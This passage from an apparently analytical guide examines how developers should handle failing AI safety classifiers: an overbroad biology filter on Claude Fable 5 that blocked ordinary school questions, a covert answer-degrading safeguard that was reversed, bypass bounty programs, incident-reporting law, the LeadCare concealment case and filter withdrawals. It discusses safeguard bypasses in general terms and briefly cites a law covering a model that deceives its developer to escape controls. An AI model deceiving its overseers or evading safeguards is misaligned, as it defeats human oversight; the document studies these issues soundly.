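The new detector is better than the old one, but OpenAI has released it more cautiously. Rijo reports that only approved researchers and expert organizations can use it, because OpenAI says it could miss watermarks or produce false positives. A similar restriction in 2023 would have let OpenAI learn whether the first detector was useful without exposing students to it.

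For images and audio, where anyone can check a file, OpenAI's *Content provenance* now warns developers that a "not detected" result does not prove that a person made the content, and advises them to add human review when the stakes are high. The advice is right, but a similar warning didn't solve the problem of false reassurance in 2023, so it is worth measuring whether users follow it.

### The biology filter on Claude Fable 5

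The biology filter on Fable 5 had the opposite problem to most failing filters. It blocked too much, and Anthropic knew that it would.

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. By June 2026, it was no longer certain that this was enough, because it was concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research and its models had become much better at real scientific work. In one test, these models did better than specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Such predictions are a step in designing gene therapies, but they could also help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic therefore routed most biology and chemistry requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, when it launched Fable 5 on June 9.

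*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small outside study, tested Fable 5 on 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, 15 from each of eight subjects.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
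| Econometrics | 0 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about which human senses detect chemicals. The overall figure of 36% blocked means little because it depends on how many biology questions the testers included. The results for single subjects are more informative. Although 15 questions is a small sample, a subject in which all 15 were blocked suggests that the filter blocks at least four in five questions of that kind.

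These results are compatible with Anthropic's figure of fewer than 5% of sessions affected at launch, because wrong flags are distributed very unevenly among users. Most users never noticed the filter, while a biology teacher could hardly use the model. When a developer estimates *C*, the harm from a wrong flag, it should therefore also consider who is affected. A thousand wrong flags would be a nuisance if spread over a thousand people, but would make the product useless to twenty biology teachers who received them all.

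The harm from a wrong flag also depends on what happens next. Anthropic intended the older model to answer flagged requests. In the outside test, which used Anthropic's command-line coding tool, a block returned an error message instead of an answer. The testers warned that one error could halt a longer automated job. In that setting, a wrong flag was much more disruptive than a slightly weaker answer would have been.

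Anthropic's broad filter was a poor product compared with a well-tuned one, but Anthropic did not have a well-tuned filter in June. The real alternative, as Anthropic argues, was to delay the model. Compared with a delay, biology users lost little, since they would have been using an older model either way, and everyone else got the new model sooner. The weakness in this case for launching is that a company has less reason to hurry to fix a filter once the model is out. Anthropic said it hoped to narrow the filter "as soon as possible", but it set no date.

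Anthropic released the retrained filter, which reduced biology fallbacks by 85%, on August 7, about two months after launch. Requests that Anthropic considers useful for both good and harmful purposes, including those in virology, toxicology and molecular design, still went to a less capable model, by then the newer Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

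Anthropic reported much less about misses. It said it had verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful biology content and dual-use research. The announcement doesn't give the sensitivity of the old or new classifier, or the number of test cases, so "generally" could mean 99% or 90%.

An invented example shows why the missing number matters. Suppose ten requests in every million are dangerous biology requests, and the retraining cut wrong flags from 20,000 to 3,000 per million. If sensitivity stayed at 99%, the retraining did not reduce safety. If it fell to 95%, misses rose from 0.1 to 0.5 per million, which is one additional miss for every 42,500 wrong flags avoided. At a cost of $1 per wrong flag, that trade is worthwhile only if a miss does less than $42,500 of harm on average. For an epidemic costing $1 trillion, the chance that a miss led to one would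 have to be below about one in 24 million. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which case is closer to the truth.

Publishing a classifier's overall miss rate would not help attackers much, though a developer may worry that it would, and details about which requests get through certainly would. OpenAI published an overall figure for the biology safeguards on GPT-5.6.

When Anthropic introduced Fable 5.1 in September, it again reported an 85% reduction for the biology filter, but this time for harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August figure had described all biology-related fallbacks, which would include correct ones. The company did not explain the difference.

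The 60% drop reported for the cybersecurity filter has a similar problem, and the policy change also accounts for part of the drop. The September announcement describes it once as fewer false positives and once as fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Interventions include correct flags. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the same model adds that the company widened the safety margin around cybersecurity because the model had become more capable. The filter still produced fewer false positives than the one on Fable 5 at launch, but it was more likely to trigger than the one on Opus 5.

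None of these figures shows whether the filters miss more than they used to. A developer that reports a drop in false positives should also report sensitivity, measured on the same date and with the same rules.

### A decision sequence

A developer facing a failing filter can work through four questions.

Before concluding that repair can restore a classifier's claimed performance, the developer needs to know why it failed and have a realistic way to fix it. The repaired version must meet the limits for both false positives and false negatives on new test cases, because moving the threshold can reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. Some failures cannot be repaired. When OpenAI launched its AI text classifier, it noted that nobody can reliably tell whether a person or an AI wrote very predictable text, such as a list of prime numbers, and more training would not have changed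 that.

In the cybersecurity example, keeping the failing filter costs $25,000 more per million requests than restricting the topic. If the service handles a million requests a day and introducing the restriction costs $100,000 in engineering and lost business, the restriction pays for itself after four days. It is therefore worth introducing if the repair will take two weeks, but not if it will take two days. Engineers tend to underestimate repair times, so the developer should check how long its earlier repairs took.

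If the failure has a high severity grade, the developer's first priority should be protecting people in the meantime, so it should restrict the model before it finishes investigating. It should also test whether the remaining safeguards stop the requests that the filter now misses, since safeguards that work well in general may not stop these. When a filter blocks too much, the developer should protect the people it blocks, for example by offering a stronger fallback model or early access for vetted professionals.

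Even if the developer can repair the old classifier, it should check whether a better one is available, since the months already spent on the old one are no reason to keep it. It should test both on the same new cases and compare which harmful requests each one catches. A new classifier with a better overall score may still miss some requests that the old one caught, and it may then be worth running both for a time.

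The answers lead to different responses.

| Situation | Response |
|---|---|
| A repair is close, and other safeguards cover the gap | Keep the filter running and repair it |
| A repair is possible but will take too long, or nothing covers the gap | Restrict the tool or the model until a repaired version passes |
| A better tool is ready | Replace the filter, then retire it |
| No repair or better tool, and the model's release depended on the filter | Restrict the model to vetted users or withdraw it |
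| No repair or better tool, and no model depends on the filter | Keep it only if it prevents more harm than it causes |

OpenAI's detector belonged in the last row from the day of its release, and it failed that row's test. The biology filter belonged in the second row. Repairing it took two months, and during that time the overbroad filter itself restricted the model's use in biology.

Every planned repair needs a deadline. If no version has met the claim by then, the developer should treat the answer to the first question as no and choose from the last three rows. Otherwise a filter can stay under repair for years because each new version seems nearly ready.

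## Telling users, customers and authorities

A developer with a failing classifier also has to decide whom to tell, how much and how soon. It can disclose that the classifier exists, how well it works or how it has failed, and users, customers and authorities need different levels of detail about these facts.

| Who | That the filter exists | How well it works | How it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked user | A message at the time of the block, with a way to appeal | How often it blocks harmless requests in that field | Whether an earlier block was a mistake |
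| Customer who built on the tool | What it should and should not block | Both error rates, by language and threshold | What changed, since when, and what to do now |
| Outside tester | Which harms are in scope | What the developer counts as a serious bypass | Whether the developer has confirmed and fixed a reported bypass |
| Authority | Where it sits among the other safeguards | Test methods and full results | Everything, including how the bypass works |
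| Public | Its purpose | Overall error rates | A summary, once publication is safe |

Customers usually have the most urgent need to know. If a company's hosted filter is failing in Spanish, the company can add human review the same day it finds out, but until then it will go on trusting the filter.

### Openness and security

Publishing a filter's weaknesses can help the people it is meant to stop, but the risk depends on what the developer publishes. Disclosing that a filter exists adds little risk, because anyone who gets a refusal already knows, and an overall miss rate gives an attacker little help. Attackers can copy an example of a request that gets through, so the developer should keep such examples from the public at least until a fix is deployed.

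Developers can safely publish a good deal about what a safety classifier is meant to block. In July 2026 Anthropic listed the uses that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. The list has four categories, from prohibited uses, such as ransomware, to benign ones, such as debugging. Writing exploits is in a high-risk category that Anthropic means to block, although security professionals do it routinely. Taking malware apart to see how it works is in the benign category. Security professionals can therefore use the list to tell that a block on writing an exploit was intended and a block on studying malware was not. But the list includes no error rates, so they can't tell how closely the classifiers follow it.

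A sudden collapse is harder to handle. If a filter's sensitivity has fallen to 30%, publishing even that figure alone encourages people to try to get past it. The developer can tell authorities and affected customers at once, restrict the model, and publish the figure once the restriction is in place, when it is of little use to attackers. Under the criteria for the hypothetical filter, this would delay the public notice by about two days. Without a set publication date, a developer could keep citing security to avoid publishing embarrassing news.

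The developer of a downloadable filter has less choice. It usually doesn't know who has copies, so it can warn users only by warning everyone, and it can't fix those copies before the warning goes out. It should describe the weakness in general terms and release the better version the same day.

### The hidden safeguard on Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, one of its safeguards was invisible to users. It covered requests aimed at developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them or designing AI chips. If the safeguard detected such a request, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful. The model's system card, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, lists three possible ways of doing this: changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity,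 and retraining a small part of the model. In contrast, the cybersecurity and biology filters openly sent the user to a weaker model.

Anthropic disclosed the measure, but on page 13 of a 319-page system card. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the company estimated the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Anthropic wanted to limit this help because recent models can speed up their own development. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and it argues in the system card (quoted in Willison, 2026) that a technical measure avoids helping the people most willing to break those terms. Anthropic later said it had hidden the measure so that it could release the model quickly with very few false positives. It explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because it has to withstand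 users' probing, while a hidden one can have a narrower target.

Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the covert limit on his work "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard, who heads a nonprofit AI research group, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for others. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics also worried about academic research.

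The most important objection for classifier design concerns mistakes. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, mkotlikov points out that a user can work around a visible block but cannot detect a silent one. If one in ten of those 300 requests were harmless, 30 harmless requests per million would get deliberately weakened answers, and users might rely on them. A student training a small model could spend weeks looking for a bug that the safeguard had caused.

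A developer that hides blocks from users also loses evidence, because users won't complain about blocks they can't see. Anthropic could still have checked the flagged requests itself, but no outsider could have tested its statement that there were very few false positives.

Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day of the release. In a statement to Wired, the company apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*). On June 11 it announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers using its API would receive a reason for each refusal. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals.

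Anthropic expected that making Fable 5's hidden safeguards visible would increase false positives. In its post, which frb1 shared in full in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the company explained that a visible safeguard is easier to work around, so keeping it robust means flagging more harmless requests until the classifiers improve. It gave no figure for the increase and pointed users to feedback buttons and an appeal form.

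The increase is a drawback, but it was worth accepting. A user who sees a wrong block can switch tools or appeal, and the appeal helps Anthropic improve the classifier. A developer can reasonably keep its detection methods secret, and it can review accounts for misuse without announcing each review, because a review doesn't alter the answer. But it should always tell users when it has altered or downgraded an answer.

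### A safe channel for outside testers

An outside tester who finds a bypass has information that the developer needs, but may have no safe way to pass it on. In their August 2026 proposal, Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting bypasses. Both run bounty programs for bypasses related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and these programs require a confidentiality agreement. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude bypasses from their programs for reporting security flaws. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI evidence of a bypass that worked on many topics, including chemical weapons, and received only an automated reply.

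Anthropic opened a more generous program that summer, after the US government's action over Fable 5. It takes reports of cybersecurity bypasses through HackerOne, a platform for reporting software flaws.

| | Anthropic's weapons bounty | Anthropic's cybersecurity program | Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can report | Researchers whom Anthropic accepts | Anyone | Users and outside researchers, after identity checks |
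| What they can publish | Nothing without consent, even after a fix | Findings, once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic | A general account after a fix or a set period, without harmful outputs or full prompts |
| Telling other affected developers | Unclear | Allowed | Allowed, and later done by a central body |
| Payment | Bounty | None | Bounty |
| Scope | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cybersecurity bypasses of Fable 5 | All serious harms, all year |

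The cybersecurity program already offers much of what the proposal asks for, except payment and broad scope. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that Anthropic made it more open because of outside pressure, since weapons bypasses are no less dangerous than cybersecurity ones, and the timing supports them. Security is also a reason to be stricter about biology, because a dangerous method can't be taken back once it is public. That justifies keeping prompts and outputs secret, but not permanently banning any mention that a bypass existed.

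In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent body to receive reports, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, give developers a limited time to fix the problem, and then publish statistics. Their model is the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from six US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI into the center's existing process. It will help only if developers respond.

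Developers may have a reason to ignore such reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that a written record of known risks could later help an injured person prove negligence. A company that never acknowledges a report can more easily claim it did not know about the risk. A legal duty to report removes some of that advantage if it covers failures discovered before anyone gets hurt.

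### What the law requires developers to report

US medical device law includes such a duty to notify, while the newer AI laws mostly require notification only after serious harm. The first two rows of the table show what would apply if the filter were a medical device.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Must the developer report a filter that underperforms, with no known harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
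| FDA: injuries and malfunctions | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if it happened again | 30 calendar days | Yes, if a repeat would be likely to cause death or serious injury |
| FDA: corrections and removals | The maker starts to correct or remove a device to reduce a risk to health | 10 working days | Yes, once it acts to reduce such a risk |
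| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Probably not |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | No |

The FDA counts any failure to meet the claims on a device's label as a malfunction, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with a maker of blood tests. By that definition, if a classifier's maker claimed 90% sensitivity in writing, a true sensitivity of 88% would be a malfunction. The maker would have to report it only if a repeat could be expected to lead to serious harm, so the maker of a filter for fake reviews would not have to report a shortfall.

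The definition of a critical safety incident in California's SB 53 covers catastrophic harm, and deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model or a loss of control over it. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured. A filter that misses more requests than it used to fits none of these descriptions. New York's lawmakers modelled the final RAISE Act closely on SB 53, so such a filter probably falls outside that law's definition too. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A developer that stays silent about a failing filter may therefore be within the law, but it takes a legal risk if it keeps advertising the old figures.

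Under the EU's AI Act, an incident is serious only if it has led, directly or indirectly, to results such as death, serious damage to health or property, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce this duty since August 2026. The voluntary code of practice gives them 2 days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm. High-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, have separate rules with a general limit of 15 days. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules for most of these systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

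A developer could therefore run a filter at half its promised sensitivity for a year without having to report it under any of the three AI laws. The developer can set itself a stricter rule modelled on the FDA's. Reporting every bypass would send the authority too many trivial cases, so the rule should cover failures that breach the written claim and could plausibly lead to serious harm. A sensible deadline would be 10 working days after the developer starts to repair or restrict the filter, and no later than 30 days after it confirms the failure.

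### The LeadCare case

The LeadCare blood lead tests show what can happen when a company hides a fault it has a duty to report. The case came before the 2021 recall of LeadCare batches, which involved a different fault but the same maker, Magellan Diagnostics. Most of the details come from a statement of facts that Magellan accepted as true in its 2024 agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice.

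In early 2013 the FDA was reviewing LeadCare Ultra, a new blood lead test for hospitals and laboratories, and asked its maker, Magellan, to test it at different temperatures and humidities. In June Magellan found that readings tended to be too low when laboratory staff took them immediately after mixing the blood with a chemical reagent, as the instructions allowed. Readings taken a day later were higher and often more accurate. Magellan's quality director told the chief executive and the chief operating officer about the fault by June 28. In July the company sent the FDA a different study, which contained no measurements of lead in blood. The FDA did not know about the fault when it cleared the test in August.

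Magellan postponed the launch and ran more studies, which repeatedly found the same problem. One internal report noted that adding a waiting time to the instructions would require submitting new data to the FDA. According to a later FDA warning letter, *Magellan Diagnostics, Inc. MARCS-CMS 532743* (2017), some results did not meet the limits Magellan had set for one of these studies, and the final report recommended widening the limits so the data would pass. Magellan released the test in December 2013 without telling customers or the FDA about the fault.

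Customers found the fault themselves. In August 2014 a hospital in Baltimore and a laboratory in Washington complained that samples gave unexpectedly low readings when tested immediately and higher ones an hour later. Magellan's quality director told one of them that the company had not been able to reproduce such large differences. In November Magellan wrote to all LeadCare Ultra customers, advising them to wait at least 24 hours before testing, but the letter misled them about the fault.

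| What Magellan told customers in November 2014 | What it knew |
|---|---|
| The problem was infrequent and limited to a small percentage of samples | In its largest study, every sample tested immediately was affected |
| It had recently identified the problem | It had first seen the problem 17 months earlier |
| It had not seen the problem in clinical trials before release | The trials had not controlled the waiting time, and other tests before release had shown the problem |

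Magellan still had not told the FDA. In March 2015 an outside statistician calculated that immediate readings were on average 53% below the reference value. At that rate, a child with a true level of 10 micrograms per deciliter would test at about 4.7, just under the level of 5 at which the CDC then recommended follow-up. The statistician repeatedly advised Magellan to report the fault, then threatened to tell the FDA if the company did not. Magellan filed a report in April. FDA inspectors found that the report on the first two complaints was 201 days late (RAPS, 2017).

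The company kept quiet for longer about LeadCare II, its best-selling product, which accounted for more than half of all US blood lead tests. Magellan's 2013 studies had indicated the same fault when users tested blood from a vein. In spring 2015 the chief executive told an employee to leave LeadCare II out of a study so that the company could keep "plausible deniability". Magellan did not warn customers or the FDA until November 2016. It estimated that users ran about 2.5 million LeadCare II tests a year and that 5% to 8% of users tested blood from a vein. If those users ran a similar share of the tests, they were running 125,000 to 200,000 tests a year on blood from a vein without a warning.

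In March 2016, while the fault in LeadCare II was still secret, Meridian Bioscience bought Magellan for $66 million, over $15 million more than the next highest offer. Magellan had not told Meridian that LeadCare II was affected. Magellan's chief executive received a bonus of about $2 million after the sale.

In 2017 the FDA asked Magellan when it had discovered the fault. The company sent a false timeline that left out the 2013 studies, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Magellan Diagnostics Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $42 Million*. On May 17 the FDA warned laboratories to stop using any LeadCare test on blood from a vein. The FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall LeadCare Plus Blood Lead Testing System* (2017) dates the recall from November 2014, when Magellan first wrote to customers, to February 2022.

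Prosecutors charged the company in May 2024. It pleaded guilty to two misdemeanors, and the government deferred felony conspiracy charges. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for Concealing Malfunction in Lead Testing Devices* lists a fine of $21.8 million, forfeiture of $10.9 million and at least $9.3 million for patients, or $42 million in all. The three executives also pleaded guilty and were sentenced in late 2025. According to the department's *Three Former Executives for Magellan Diagnostics Sentenced for False Statements*, the chief executive got a year of home detention and a $10,000 fine, and the chief operating officer got nine months and $20,000. The quality director got a year of probation, half of it in home detention, and a $600 fine.

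Patients were harmed the most. The department estimated in 2024 that tens of thousands of children and other patients had received falsely low results, though in its 2025 announcement it referred to thousands. The money for patients came with a requirement to find people whom a faulty test might have harmed up to 11 years earlier.

By concealing the fault, Magellan also delayed the search for its cause. Its staff had warned in June 2014 that the company had to find the cause. After the FDA became involved, it asked Becton Dickinson, which made many of the blood collection tubes, to run tests. They showed that a chemical in some rubber stoppers could release gases that bind to lead in the sample, making it harder to detect. The FDA's *Safety Issue on Magellan Diagnostics LeadCare Testing Systems* describes this as one contributing factor. If Magellan had reported the fault in 2013, the FDA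 could have asked for those tests years earlier.

Meanwhile, customers were following Magellan's advice to wait 24 hours. The FDA found that the company had never validated this wait, and at least one customer who followed the advice still got low results. On May 1, 2017, Magellan told customers to stop waiting and to avoid certain tubes. Later that month it told them not to test blood from a vein at all.

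Magellan broke reporting rules that have no equivalent for safety classifiers. A developer that found a similar fault in its classifier before release and said nothing might not break any reporting law, and no inspector would investigate when it learned of the fault.

### What a failure notice should contain

In its November 2014 letter, Magellan told customers about a fault and what to do, but left out the figures and dates they needed to judge the risk. OpenAI's note withdrawing its text detector gave no new measurement, so it was also of little help to a teacher wondering about past results. A sound notice gives measured figures instead of words such as "infrequent", and states when the failure began, when it was found, and what the developer does not yet know.

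Suppose the filter fails its Spanish tests in April, as in the earlier example, and the developer restricts the model. The developer's notice to companies that build on the model could contain the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| What failed | Version 3.2 of the filter for malicious software, in Spanish only |
| Size of the failure | Caught 446 of 500 harmful test requests on April 10 and 441 of 500 on April 12; the claim is at least 90% |
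| When it began | After March 10, when the filter caught 462 of 500; exact date unknown |
| When the developer knew | First low result on April 10, confirmed on April 12 |
| Severity | Class II, graded by a reviewer outside the filter team |
| Known harm | None found so far; review of past traffic is half complete |
| Cause | Unknown |
| What the developer has done | Since April 13, sent Spanish computer security requests from unvetted accounts to a less capable model |
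| What customers should do | Restore any human checks they dropped because of the filter; review Spanish computer security conversations since March 10 |
| What the notice leaves out | Examples of missed requests, which the developer has given to the authority |
| Next update | April 20, even if there is no news |
| Contact | A named person who can answer questions and take reports of harm |

The developer should ask each customer to confirm receipt and call those who do not reply. If a later finding changes the advice, the developer should send a new notice telling customers which earlier instruction no longer applies. It should keep the old notice available so that customers can work out which advice they were following on a given day. The public version of a notice can omit the instructions for customers but should keep the figures and dates.

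## Carrying out a withdrawal

A developer withdrawing a safety classifier has to follow the right order. If it switches the classifier off first, the model runs unguarded, and if it deletes the records too early, it can't find out whom the classifier's mistakes affected. The table lists eight steps, each with the nearest practice in US device recalls.

| Step | What the developer does | Nearest FDA practice |
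|---|---|---|
| Interim protection | Puts in a substitute filter or restricts the model | Replacing a defective device with an equivalent, or allowing use with precautions |
| Notice | Tells everyone who relies on the filter | A recall notice, which customers pass on to their own customers |
| End of new use | Refuses new users and removes the filter from default settings | An instruction to stop distribution and use immediately |
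| Switch-over | Moves users to the replacement | Correction or removal of the device |
| Confirmation | Checks that nobody still relies on the old filter | Effectiveness checks by the maker and audit checks by the FDA |
| Lookback | Re-examines past decisions | No close equivalent; in an ordered recall, the FDA may require the maker to notify patients |
| Records | Keeps the filter, its test results and a history of the withdrawal | Status reports and a closing record |
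| Closing | Declares the withdrawal finished | Termination of the recall |

Some steps can overlap, as they do in device recalls. The lookback should start early because the developer may be deleting old traffic every day.

### From interim protection to switch-over

According to the FDA's recall manual, a manufacturer under a recall order may have to replace its defective devices immediately, even with a competitor's. A developer withdrawing a classifier should likewise be willing to use a competitor's for a few weeks. When patients had no alternative, the FDA has let them keep using a recalled device with safety precautions. Similarly, a developer with no replacement could leave the failing classifier on while staff review every conversation on the affected topic.

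A withdrawal notice has to reach people the developer doesn't know. Suppose a company builds a hosted filter into a homework chatbot and sells it to schools. The filter's developer can write to the company but not to the schools. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Recall communications*, customers who receive a recall notice should follow it immediately and, where necessary, extend the recall to their own customers. A classifier developer can put the same duty in its contracts. The rules also keep promotional material out of recall notices, so a withdrawal notice should not advertise the next version.

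Anyone who starts using the classifier during a withdrawal would soon have to replace it, so the developer should stop opening accounts and raising usage limits, and should remove the classifier from its sample code.

*Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning*, a course chapter on AI systems that handle personal data, recommends that developers switching to a new system list everything that depends on the old one. For critical systems, it also recommends running both together for a short time. If the old classifier is failing, only the new one should decide what to block during this period, while the developer records the old one's labels for comparison.

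Customers also need to know what their software does when a filter stops responding. Some programs block everything, but others let everything through, which removes the protection without any visible error. Customers can check this by disconnecting the filter from a test copy of their system.

### Checking that the old filter is out of use

An effectiveness check verifies that customers received a recall notice and acted on it. Makers usually do these checks themselves, and the regulation reproduced by FindLaw sets five levels of checking. The table applies these levels to a hosted filter with 400 customers. The last column gives the upper 95% limit on the number of customers still relying on the old filter if every customer contacted has stopped using it.

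| Level | Share of customers contacted | Customers contacted, out of 400 | Customers who could still rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All | 400 | 0 |
| B | Between 10% and 100% | 200, for example | 4 |
| C | 10% | 40 | 27 |
| D | 2% | 8 | About 120 |
| E | None | 0 | Unknown |

A developer with 400 customers can manage level A. Its logs already show which customers still send requests to the old filter. But a customer that has stopped sending them may have installed a replacement or may be running its model with no filter, and the logs look the same either way, so the developer has to ask each customer what it uses now. For dangerous topics, it should also ask the customer to send a few known harmful requests through its new setup.

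The FDA may also run audit checks. For serious recalls, its staff should assign these within 10 working days after customers have been notified, but late enough that they have had time to act. If a customer received the product but no notice, the maker's customer list may be incomplete, and the FDA may compare it with shipping records and invoices. A classifier developer can likewise compare its mailing list with its billing records and traffic logs.

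These audits often don't happen. In GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, FDA officials said they often skip in-person audit checks and reviews of manufacturers' status reports because they lack staff. Before a withdrawal begins, a classifier developer should name an auditor from outside the filter team and reserve that person's time.

### The end of Perspective API

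Perspective API, the toxicity filter run by Google's Jigsaw unit, is an example of a planned withdrawal. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 as a free service. At its peak it handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the New York Times.

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the company would handle requests for access and higher usage limits until February 2026 and keep Perspective running until December 31, 2026. Existing users had about ten months between the end of those requests and the shutdown. Jigsaw offers no direct migration support, though it mentions that other tools have drawn on Perspective. It attributes the shutdown to the evolution of AI and "less demand for a standalone tool", and does not mention poor performance.

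The reason for a withdrawal affects what users have to do. Jigsaw's stated reason for closing Perspective is a fall in demand, so publishers can keep using it until the last day while they test a replacement. If Jigsaw had closed it because it had become inaccurate, publishers would have had to stop relying on it at once and review the decisions it had influenced. The FDA makes a similar distinction and does not treat the removal of a product that breaks no rule as a recall. A developer that retires a tool for lack of demand can also choose the date, so it has less excuse for not helping users switch.

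A tool closed for lack of demand may still have worked badly. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) collects many reports of faults. In one, Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A publisher with Hindi readers has good reason to review past decisions, regardless of why Jigsaw closed the service.

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers used it as a measuring instrument in 140 of them, of which 50 studied online discussion, 29 filtered training data for language models, and 61 evaluated language models. Some developers used Perspective both to filter a model's training data and to grade the finished model, so they could not detect the filter's mistakes from the grade.

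Jigsaw also retrained Perspective from time to time and did not let users stay on a fixed version. Retraining was reasonable because slurs and coded language change, but Jigsaw announced updates only in an online group and said it could not cover every update there. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 test by Pozzobon and colleagues, who rescored a standard collection of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the order of 37 language models in a public toxicity ranking. A researcher who compared an old score with a new one could have mistaken a change in Perspective for an improvement in a model.

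Nobody will be able to repeat those measurements after the shutdown, so Hartmann and colleagues urge researchers to save Perspective's scores before then, along with the query date, the threshold and, where available, the version. The team has released scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. It also asks Jigsaw to release its model versions and the instructions it gave the people who labelled the training data, and to fund a successor or hand the project to a group that can maintain it.

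For the longer term, they set out ten requirements for a replacement. These include a citable version for every result, separate performance figures for each language, and funding from several institutions, so that no single funder can end the service by leaving. They want three scholarly associations to set up a permanent working group, which could also take custody of tools that companies retire. Meta set a precedent in 2022 when it transferred Dynabench, a testing platform that began inside the company, to the nonprofit MLCommons instead of closing it.

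Saving the scores is inexpensive and clearly worthwhile, but a publisher can't use saved scores to moderate new comments. Handing over the models could help, although Hartmann and colleagues have not estimated the cost. Releasing the models publicly would also let people practice evading other filters trained on Jigsaw's data, such as the open tool Detoxify. That risk is probably acceptable for toxic comments, but it would not be for a retired filter against weapons, which a custodian should make available only to vetted researchers.

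### Why a downloadable filter cannot be recalled

Jigsaw can end Perspective for everyone by switching off its servers. A downloaded filter runs on the user's machine without contacting its developer, and the user can copy it freely. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2016), "stock recovery" means removing a product that has never left its maker's control. A developer can no longer do this once someone has downloaded its filter.

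Copies of Meta's Llama Guard have spread beyond the official release. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* notes that users must request access to the models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, so Meta could learn who downloaded the official copies. But its license for Llama Guard 3, reproduced in PaddleNLP's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, lets users reproduce, distribute and modify the model. Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 Model Card* includes instructions for running a copy from an account called project-free-llama, and Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 4 12B NVFP4* describes a compressed version from another user. Compression can change a model's answers, so Meta's test results may not apply to that version. Similarly, under the FDA's manual, a customer that turns a recalled product into a new one may need to start a new recall.

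Meta handles old versions mainly by releasing successors. Llama Guard 4 appeared on Hugging Face on April 29, 2025, according to NVIDIA's *Llama Guard 4 12B* (2025), and *Model Cards & Prompt formats* calls it Meta's latest safeguard model. Microsoft's model catalogue still listed Llama Guard 3 in August 2025, when the entry, Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, was last updated. Keeping both available is reasonable because Meta designed them to guard different generations of its Llama models.

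Meta was more direct about Prompt Guard, a small filter that detects bypasses and hidden instructions. *Llama Prompt Guard 2* says developers "should migrate" to the new version and calls it a drop-in replacement for all uses. It sets no deadline and gives no error rates for the old version, so users can't judge how urgent the change is. The same page says the new version no longer has a separate label for injected instructions, so a program that depends on that label would never receive it. Users should therefore test even a drop-in replacement before relying on it.

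The developer of a downloadable filter still has four ways to influence its users.

| Measure | What it can achieve | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Reaches users whom the developer cannot identify | Many users will never see it |
| Marked version | Shows "withdrawn" on the download page and in the filter's description | Copies elsewhere keep the old description |
| License terms | Require users to pass on warnings and stop using a withdrawn version | Hard to enforce against unknown users, and of little use unless the original license included them |
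| Successor | Gives users a practical reason to switch | Users have to test and install it |
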